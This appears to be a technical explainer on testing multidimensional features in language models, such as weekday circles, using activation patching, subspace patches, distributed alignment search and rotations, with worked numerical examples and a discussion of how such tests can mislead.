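# Testing Multidimensional Features with Subspace Interventions, and How the Tests Can Mislead

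## What is a multidimensional feature, and what would show that a model uses it?

A multidimensional feature is a concept that a neural network represents in two or more dimensions and that does not break up into simpler, lower-dimensional pieces. The usual example is the days of the week, which several language models represent on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers look for such shapes in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into variables and the procedures that act on them. Finding the circle doesn't show that the model computes with it, so they overwrite the part of the model's internal state that holds the circle and check whether its answer changes. But this test can succeed even when the model does not normally use the circle.

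### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation.

Most of the activations relevant here are in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of a token's starting vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but suppose one has three and the embedding is (1, 0, 2). An attention layer, which moves information between token positions, adds (0, 3, 0). An MLP layer, which works on one position at a time, adds (1, −2, 3). The stream is now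 (2, 1, 5).

The MLP layer maps the stream to a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It applies a non-linear function there, then multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{out}$ to get back to the stream's size. For example, if four hidden neurons have the values (1, 0, 1, 2) and the columns of $W_{out}$ are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), the sum of the columns weighted by the neuron values is (1, −2, 3), the contribution above. The hidden values (1, 1, 0, 3) give the same output, because they differ from the first set by (0, 1, −1, 1), which $W_{out}$ maps to zero.

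Directions like this make up the kernel of the matrix. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output matrix in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its kernel has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. A direction in the kernel could track the weekday perfectly across prompts and still have no effect on anything downstream.

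A direction is a vector of length one. We find how much of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ lies along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. Scaling $\mathbf{v}$ by that number gives the part of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{v}$. This operation is called orthogonal projection. For $\mathbf{h}$ = (2, 1, 5) and $\mathbf{v}$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the number is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, the part along $\mathbf{v}$ is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder, which is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$, is (0.8, −0.6, 5).

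A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. Two independent directions give a plane. For example, projecting (2, 1, 5) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (2, 1, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The coordinate axes have no special meaning in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a concept to occupy a single coordinate, and researchers have to search for the right direction or subspace.

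### One feature, one direction

For years most of that search assumed that each concept has one direction, which is the usual reading of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation, which says that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. The survey separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have read sentiment, book release dates and the latitude of cities off single directions, and adding a vector to the activations can push a model's text towards a topic. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and the survey lists several, including the weekday and month circles. *Understanding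 AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that his team's earlier definition of a feature had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. A circular feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. If the angle represents the weekday and the distance from the centre represents how strongly that weekday is present, scaling makes "Tuesday" stronger without turning it into another day. Olah thought linearity was much more fundamental, since most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of linearity would mean starting again.

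### A definition of irreducibility

Any two directions span a plane, so a plane alone is not enough to make a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed an additional criterion in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that maps each input in some subset of all inputs to a point in $d_f$ dimensions, and they call the feature active on that subset. For example, a function that maps number tokens to their values is a one-dimensional feature, active on number tokens. Over a large body of text, the points form a cloud that is denser where inputs are more common, and the criterion concerns the cloud's shape.

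A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud, $\mathbf{f} \mapsto \mathbf{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}$, splits its coordinates into two groups $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The distribution is separable, $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, so that knowing $\mathbf{a}$ tells one nothing about $\mathbf{b}$. Their illustration is the latitude and longitude of places.
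- The distribution is a mixture, $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$ with $0<w<1$. For a share $w$ of the inputs $\mathbf{b}$ sits exactly at zero and only $\mathbf{a}$ varies; the last term covers the remaining inputs, which do not overlap with these. A code for dog breeds in which every breed has its own coordinate is a mixture, since no dog switches on two of them.

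If no rotation and shift satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible. Real point clouds rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead of a yes-or-no test.

The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates supplies about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. Zero means fully separable. Consider seven equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, and turn the axes until Monday lies on the first one. The other six days now fall into three pairs that share a first coordinate. That coordinate therefore either identifies Monday or leaves two days open, which comes to $\log_2 7 - 6/7$, about 1.95 bits out of the 2.81 needed to pin down the day. No other rotation brings the number lower, so an ideal weekday circle is far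 from separable. For real two-dimensional clouds, Engels and colleagues sweep through 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each.

The mixture index starts from a straight line drawn across the cloud. Let $g = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$ be a number that is zero for points on the line and grows in size with their distance from it, and let $g_{\mathrm{rms}}$ be its root mean square over all inputs. The index is then

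$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ \Pr\big(|g| < \epsilon\, g_{\mathrm{rms}}\big).$$

The formula gives the largest share of points in the cloud that a narrow straight strip can cover, in any direction and position. The constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.1, fixes the width of the strip relative to the typical size of $g$. A high share suggests a mixture. With ten equally common dog breeds, a strip along the zero line of one breed's coordinate covers 90 per cent of the inputs. A strip across the seven-point circle covers at most two points, or 29 per cent.

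### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which most people use to find single directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for every vector it uses. If the activations contain a circle, two dictionary vectors could span its plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the circle, and the penalty discourages that. Training tends instead to produce many vectors spread around the circle, each active for one arc of it. These vectors all lie in one plane, so many of them point in similar directions, and a clustering algorithm can group them.

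The method is to group dictionary vectors by the angle between them, rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and examine the resulting cloud by eye or with the two indices. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked through about half of the clusters. Three showed clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they looked through roughly 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found the days and months again, with extra details such as "winter" activating a region between December and January.

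Each circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components, the directions along which the rebuilt cloud varied second and third most. The first component tracked intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

It is debatable how much this supports the definition. The GPT-2 clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score from the two indices. Those ranks are high, but Engels and colleagues could not say whether the other high-scoring clusters are multidimensional features that nobody has yet interpreted. In Mistral 7B, they found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible feature.

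A more basic worry is that one-dimensional features could produce a cloud that looks irreducible. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues describe their definition as "purely statistical and not intervention based", and they sketch an alternative in an appendix. Under this alternative, a subspace represents a quantity on some set of prompts if replacing only the part of one prompt's activation inside the subspace with the same part of another's always gives the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. They don't use this as their main definition because it requires a fixed set of prompts, which rules out unsupervised searches for unknown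 features.

### Decoding, changing and using

When somebody writes that a model "has" a weekday circle, they may mean any of three things:

1. An observer can decode the weekday from the subspace, for instance by fitting a linear map (a probe) from activations to days.
2. Changing the activation inside the subspace changes the output as one would expect from a changed weekday.
3. The model's normal computation runs through the subspace: on ordinary prompts, later layers get the weekday from there.

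Being able to decode a feature from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, if a weekday is encoded only in the kernel of an MLP's output matrix, a probe can read it from the MLP's hidden activations, but no later layer can. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", when random guessing among the days would get about 7. GPT-2 may use the circle for something else, but a plot of the circle can't show whether it does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) make the general point in *Spokes, not a Ring* that observed geometry has to be distinguished from the computation inferred from it.

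Most of the dispute is about whether the model uses a feature, which is harder to establish than whether an intervention changes the output. An intervention can change the output without showing how the model normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues argue that a subspace intervention can change the output just as if the feature had changed, but through a pathway that carries no signal in normal runs.

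A weak response to an intervention also does not prove that the model ignores the subspace, because some models contain backup components that take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

### Replacing a whole activation

The simplest causal test leaves subspaces out of it and replaces an entire activation, a procedure that goes by the name of activation patching. It needs two prompts. The base prompt is the one whose run the researcher changes, and the source prompt supplies the replacement. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with landmarks:

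1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation at a chosen site, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation at the same site with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the prediction.

If the patch changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the site matters for recalling where the landmark is. Often the result falls between those of the two unpatched runs, so researchers compare logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 5 points before the patch and trails it by 3 afterwards, the logit difference has moved by 8. The logit difference also shows smaller shifts that leave "Rome" ahead.

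The difference between two prompts determines what a successful patch between them can locate. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" are both in English, mention a landmark, and need a place name to follow, so patching between them doesn't show where the model handles those shared properties. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between an English prompt and an Italian one about the same building would instead locate where the model stores the language.

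A patch also tests different things depending on which run receives it. Copying an activation from a prompt that the model completes correctly into a corrupted version of that prompt tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the site is necessary. The results can differ when the answer depends on two components together. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring back the correct answer, but corrupting either one is enough to lose it.

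The choice of layer also matters, because an activation carries the results of everything computed upstream of it. Patching the residual stream at the last token position after the final layer will always bring over the source answer, because no later layers remain, so we learn very little from its success about how the model found the answer. A successful patch at an early layer, on the token that names the landmark, is more informative, because the later layers still have to compute the answer from the new value.

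Even then, the patch has replaced every number at the site. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, that means all 768 numbers, which encode the landmark's location and anything else that differs between the two prompts. The patch therefore doesn't show whether the location occupied a line, a plane or something larger, and the same would hold for a weekday. Testing whether the model uses a circle requires a patch that changes only the part of the activation that lies in the circle's plane.

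## How does a subspace patch work, and how is the subspace found?

A subspace patch replaces the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. The replacement takes one line of linear algebra, but finding the right subspace is much harder.

### The patch formula

Suppose an activation $\mathbf{h}$ has $d$ numbers and the subspace has $k$ dimensions. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns span the subspace and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Then $\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{R}$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $\mathbf{h}$ by $\mathbf{R}^\top$ gives its $k$ coordinates in the subspace. Multiplying those coordinates by $\mathbf{R}$ gives $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}$, a vector of $d$ numbers that is the part of $\mathbf{h}$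 inside the subspace. The remainder is $\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}$.

The patch takes the remainder from the base and the inside part from the source:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} - \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}\big) + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}).$$

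The patch subtracts the base activation from the source activation and adds to the base only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. For example, let the base activation be (2, 1, 5) and the source activation (−1, 4, 7). If the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the result is (−1, 4, 5). If it is the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the base's coordinate along that direction is 2 and the source's is 2.6, so the patch adds 0.6 times the direction and gives (2.36, 1.48, 5). When $k = d$, the subspace is the entire space and the formula reduces to a whole-state patch.

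### One coordinate or two

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius one, in calendar order, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The base prompt mentions Monday and the source prompt mentions Thursday. Replacing both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's gives Thursday. Replacing only the first gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday because they share a first coordinate. Replacing only the second gives (1, 0.43), which is outside the circle but still closest to Monday.

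A better choice of direction helps, but only for one pair at a time. The direction from Monday to Thursday, roughly (−0.97, 0.22), contains the whole difference between them, so patching Thursday into Monday along it gives Thursday exactly. Patching Tuesday into Monday along the same direction gives (0.47, 0.12), which is well inside the circle and still closest to Monday. A test that only swaps one pair of days can therefore succeed with one dimension even if the days form a circle. Comparing one dimension with two is not very informative unless the pairs cover all seven days.

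Patching too few coordinates can also push an activation out of the region it normally occupies. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a disc of radius $r$. If the disc is centred at the origin, with the source at $(r, 0)$ and the base at $(0, r)$, taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They extend the proof to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Swapping both coordinates of the weekday plane avoids the problem inside the plane, but no real prompt may produce the new weekday in combination with the rest of the base activation.

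### Distributed alignment search

A researcher who suspects a particular plane can patch it immediately. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a subspace when the researcher doesn't know which one to try. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier work had swapped individual neurons or groups of neurons, which assumes each variable has its own neurons.

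Their toy example shows how that assumption fails. A network with two hidden units computes "A and B" from inputs that are 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we copy the first hidden unit from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). If that unit held the first input, the answer should become "true", but the hidden values now add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate, and then restore the rotation, the answer becomes "true", because the network's variable for the first input is spread over both units.

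DAS searches for such a rotation by gradient descent. For a weekday question, it works as follows:

1. Write a causal model, which is a small program with named variables that solves the task. For questions such as "What day is three days after Monday?", Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use an input day, an offset and an output day.
2. Pair up prompts and work out what each swap should do. Suppose the source asks for three days after Monday and the base for one day after Friday. Swapping the input day should give Tuesday, swapping the offset should give Monday, and swapping the output day should give Thursday. The unpatched answer is Saturday, so this pair distinguishes all three variables.
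3. Freeze the language model's weights. Choose a site, a variable and a number of dimensions $k$, and give $\mathbf{R}$ some starting value.
4. Run the model on base prompts with the patch in place. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the causal model's answer. Gradient descent lowers it by changing $\mathbf{R}$ alone, while the software keeps the columns orthonormal.
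5. Score the finished subspace on pairs that were not in the training set.
6. Repeat for other values of $k$, and for other layers and token positions.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Write $\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{R}\leftarrow s}(b)$ for the language model's answer to base prompt $b$ after a patch from source $s$, and $\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ for the causal model's answer after the corresponding swap of variable $V$. Over a set $D$ of test pairs,

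$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{R}\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline. If the pairs are random, about one in seven has the same input day in both prompts, so even a patch that does nothing would score about 14 per cent for the input day. In a task with yes-or-no answers the floor is more like 50 per cent.

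Feucht and colleagues' method is a good example of current practice. For each task they drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers correctly, and held back 512 of them for testing. They started $\mathbf{R}$ inside the span of the top principal components, which stabilises training, and tried every $k$ from 1 to 8, or up to 16 on harder tasks. The largest $k$ usually worked best. For weekdays, the best subspaces had eight dimensions and scored over 98 per cent on the test pairs. However, the model answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, so the test pairs must mostly be new combinations of prompts that also occur in training. We therefore can't tell from this score whether the subspace would work on a differently worded question.

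DAS identifies a subspace but not a preferred set of axes inside it. For any rotation $\mathbf{Q}$ within the subspace, $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q})^\top = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{R}^\top = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top$, so $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}$ produces the same patch as $\mathbf{R}$ and therefore the same loss. The columns of $\mathbf{R}$ need not correspond to the cosine and sine of the weekday's angle.

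A successful patch also does not establish what shape the days form inside the subspace. Swapping coordinates between real prompts can work whether the days form a circle in calendar order, a circle in scrambled order, or seven scattered points. Seven average activations, one for each day, always fit into six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so an eight-dimensional subspace has room for any arrangement of them. To learn the shape, a researcher has to plot the points, fit a probe, or move an activation to a position calculated from the supposed shape.

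### What the first experiments found

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match ($w = x$ and $y = z$) or neither does. They trained small feed-forward networks, with 16 or 32 units per hidden layer, to solve the task perfectly, and then compared three causal models. One has both equalities as variables, one has only the left equality, and one has only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer for every input, so the network's behaviour can't be used to choose between them.

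In the first hidden layer of the 16-unit network, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent for the model with both equalities, using eight dimensions for each. With one dimension each, it still reached 88 per cent. The best alignment a search found with groups of raw neurons scored 60 per cent. The search did not try every possible group, which Geiger and colleagues estimate would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, for a 32-unit layer, compared with 502 seconds for DAS. IIA for the identity of the first object never exceeded 55 per cent, close to chance.

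They then tested whether the subspace for the left equality contained a simpler variable, the identity of the first object. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find a subspace half the size within it that acted as that identity. This smaller subspace scored 50 or 51 per cent, so at this point the network seems to have kept the relation between the objects but not the objects. These figures are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they slightly overstate the method's accuracy, though a matrix of at most 32 by 32 numbers can't overfit much to 640,000 pairs.

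The second experiment also seemed to succeed at first. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". In about half of the examples, a negation reverses the relation. The causal model has two yes-or-no variables: whether the first word entails the second, and whether there is a negation. At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 100 per cent.

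But a second rotation inside the entailment subspace, trained to act as the identity of one of the words, scored 97 to 98 per cent. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT had stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the subspace passed the entailment test without containing an entailment variable. (The neuron-search scores in the table for BERT are identical to those for the equality network, presumably through a copying error, so they are no use for comparison.)

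The same thing could happen with weekdays. Suppose a subspace holds the input day and the offset separately. Patching it copies both from the source, later layers add them, and the model gives the source's answer. The subspace would pass a test for the output day even though the model had not computed it yet.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the equality task is at chance. Training couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. I think that reading is too generous for the large networks, because the search found directions in them that moved the output in the desired way even though the networks had learned nothing.

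### Learning the size of the subspace

Plain DAS leaves $k$ to trial and error. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, one should in principle run it 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with a trainable mask and called the result Boundless DAS. Here $\mathbf{R}$ is a square matrix that rotates the whole activation, and two boundaries, $b$ and $b'$, mark off the rotated coordinates that belong to a variable. Coordinate $i$ gets the weight

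$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b'-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a number called the temperature. The patched coordinate is $m_i$ times the source's value plus $1-m_i$ times the base's. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and a temperature of 1, for example, coordinate 2 has a weight of 0.64 and coordinate 5 a weight of 0.12. Since the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries at the same time as it adjusts the rotation. The temperature falls during training. At 0.1, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round all weights to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary subspace patch.

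They applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asks it to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices, and Alpaca gets 85 per cent of these right. The researchers again compared several causal models that would all solve the task:

| Variable in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 90% | about 50% |
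| The same, plus: is it below the upper price? | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint between the two prices | 70% | about 60% |
| The price range as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

The first two exceed their baselines by 36 points or more, and the last two by about 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with the limits.

The alignments also carried over to new prompts. A subspace trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars did as well on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, with an IIA of about 95 per cent on both. Putting irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, reduced the best IIA for the two-limit model only from 86 to 83 per cent. These results are better evidence than the training score, because Boundless DAS also found alignments of up to 69 per cent on a randomly initialised model of the same size. That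 is about the score from always giving the most common answer, and it dropped to zero on all the robustness checks.

The learned size of a subspace is the amount of space that training ended up using, which may be far larger than the number of dimensions the feature needs. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the space, or about 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, although a yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension.

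### How researchers use DAS now

Most studies from 2026 keep the 2023 method and differ in how they set $k$. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fixes it at one. *What's in a Name?* (2026) in effect does the same, since it trains a single direction for how strongly a model relies on drug-name affixes, then steers the model along it. A study that fixes $k$ at one can show that one direction is enough to shift an answer, but it can't show that a concept needs two.

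In other work, training determines the size of the subspace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to avoid a manual search over sizes. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes a variant that assigns each rotated dimension to one variable or to none, so different variables can have different numbers of dimensions.

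Studies also score patches differently. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses IIA in the usual way, counting how often a patch flips the model's answer from "metaphor" to "literal" or back. The multilingual syntax study instead measures how much the probability of the source's answer rises relative to the fall in the probability of the base's answer, which detects shifts too small to change the model's answer. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), another study of syntax, also trains a control patch for every patch, using the same pairs with the labels flipped.

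### Choosing the subspace without training on the output

DAS selects a subspace for its effect on the model's answer, and with some training losses, patching that subspace can change the answer more than patching the whole activation would. Three common alternatives choose the subspace from the activations alone and only then patch it.

One way to find the subspace is to average the activations for each day and take the top two principal components of the seven averages. This requires no assumption about the order of the days, but the directions with the most variance may not matter for the task. The top component may also track intensity, as in the circles that Engels and colleagues reported.

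To fit a circular probe, researchers first assign each day an angle on a circle, which fixes the order of the days. Feucht and colleagues reduce the activations to five principal components and use least squares to fit a linear map from these components to the cosine and sine of each day's angle. The map's two directions span a plane that one can patch.

The best direction for reading a variable may not be the direction along which the model's activations change with it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(x + n, n)$, where $x$ is the variable and $n$ is noise. A probe recovers $x$ exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71). Let the base be (2, 2), with $x = 0$, and the source (6, 2), with $x = 4$. A patch along the probe's direction gives (4, 0). The probe now returns the source's value of 4, but a later layer that takes its input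 from the first coordinate gets only half of the change. The patch also changes the second coordinate from 2 to 0, although it was 2 in both prompts.

The simplest choice is a difference of means, such as the average activation on Thursday prompts minus the average on Monday prompts. It suits concepts with two values. Seven days have up to six independent differences, so weekdays would require combining several of them, which gives something like principal components. Although the averages come from natural activations, Grant and colleagues found that patches along a mean difference moved activations away from their usual distribution, as Boundless DAS did.

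Researchers can also compare a subspace chosen in one of these ways with one found by DAS. Feucht and colleagues project a probe's direction onto the DAS subspace and divide the length of the projection by the length of the original direction. This ratio is 1 if the direction lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For a random direction and an eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected ratio is about 0.04.

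For a comparison by IIA, the best source is a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*. It includes DAS, principal components, the features of sparse autoencoders, single neurons and whole-state patches. For the three methods in the middle, a trained mask selects the useful components, so they get some help from the output too, but only in choosing among directions that already exist. These are results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

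| Method | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city | Carried digit in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Neurons, with mask | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components, with mask | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
| Autoencoder features, with mask | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole-state patch | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

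DAS scores highest in every column, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions to maximise this kind of score. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that DAS subspaces are closer to what the model uses. The lead was also only one point on a set of school science questions, where masked principal components scored 83 per cent and DAS 84 per cent at the best layer for the position of the right option. The whole-state patch does badly in the table because the tests require changing one variable while leaving others unchanged, such as changing a city's country but not its continent.

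Newer methods have narrowed this lead or surpassed it. The method in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry and beats autoencoder features by up to 15 points on the multiple-choice task, again with a trained mask. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition on the same benchmark made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. One risk of non-linear maps is that a flexible enough map may align a network with almost any causal model.

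The carried digit is hard for every method. On Gemma-2, a smaller model, all of them performed at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with Boundless DAS. In two checkpoints of a model, the learned regions took up about half of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, yet the patch produced the predicted answer in one of 64 held-out pairs for one checkpoint (1.6 per cent) and eight of 64 for the other (12.5 per cent). A large subspace therefore doesn't guarantee a high IIA. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the causal model may be wrong, the variable may be non-linear or at another site, or the training may have got stuck. For this reason, Wu and colleagues warn against treating a failed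 search as proof that the structure is missing.

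## How is a circular feature moved, and what happened when it was?

A swap can only move an activation to a position produced by some source prompt. If the weekdays lie on a circle, a researcher can instead calculate where an activation should go, move it there, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. This tests the supposed shape as well as the plane that contains it. Engels and colleagues ran this test for weekdays and months in two language models, and later studies of the weekday circle build on it.

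### Ways to move a point in a plane

Let $\mathbf{V}$ be a matrix whose two orthonormal columns span the plane. (The patch formula called this matrix $\mathbf{R}$, but here $\mathbf{R}$ is a rotation.) Let the centre of the circle be $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the average activation over the prompts. An activation $\mathbf{h}$ has the coordinates $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{V}^\top(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$ in the plane.

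The subspace patch swaps in the source's coordinates and assumes nothing about how the days are arranged in the plane.

Setting a point replaces $\mathbf{z}$ with coordinates $\mathbf{p}$ that the researcher has calculated:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{V}(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{z}).$$

In the earlier example of a circle with radius one, $\mathbf{p}$ for Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43). This operation works without a source prompt, but only if the researcher has the right shape. If the researcher has the order of the days wrong, the activation ends up at some other day.

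A rotation moves the activation by an angle $\varphi$ from wherever it is now:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{V}\big(\mathbf{R}(\varphi)-\mathbf{I}\big)\mathbf{V}^\top(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}), \qquad \mathbf{R}(\varphi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}.$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ removes the old coordinates before the rotated ones are added. For the prompt "Two days from Tuesday is", Tuesday lies at (0.62, 0.78), one seventh of a turn from Monday. Rotating it by two sevenths of a turn, or about 103 degrees, gives (−0.90, 0.43), which is Thursday. The offset in the prompt is still two days, so if the model gets the starting day from this plane, its answer should change from Thursday to Saturday.

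The formula subtracts $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ because the circle may not be centred at the origin. Suppose its centre is at (3, 0) in the plane, which puts Tuesday at (3.62, 0.78). The same rotation about the origin would send Tuesday to (−1.57, 3.36), more than five radii from the circle's centre.

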